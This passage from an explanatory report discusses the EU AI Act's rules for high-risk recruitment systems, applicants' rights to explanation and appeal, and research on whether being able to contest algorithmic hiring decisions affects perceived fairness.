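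The EU's AI Act classes specified recruitment systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. This duty falls on companies and does not by itself give rejected applicants a way to appeal. Article 86 separately provides a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions. Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

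None of these experiments followed applicants who used such rights, so they cannot show whether using them changes how people react. Yurrita's participants only read that Kim could appeal, and the job seekers in the 2026 survey chose between descriptions. The closest evidence is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite a study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of several appeal designs made people see an algorithmic decision as fairer. In a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

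A right may also be hard to use. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that people wanted help understanding and contesting a decision, and wanted responsibility for it to be properly assigned.

To test how appeals affect people's reactions, researchers could offer a review to a random half of rejected applicants and survey everyone. Simply comparing applicants who appeal with those who don't would be misleading, because those who appeal are probably angrier or more confident to begin with. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of being heard from the effect of winning, since a successful appeal also reverses the rejection. Older research on human decisions suggests that being heard can help by itself. In a 1990 experiment by Lind and colleagues, people considered a decision fairer if they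 could give their opinion, even when it was too late to change the result.
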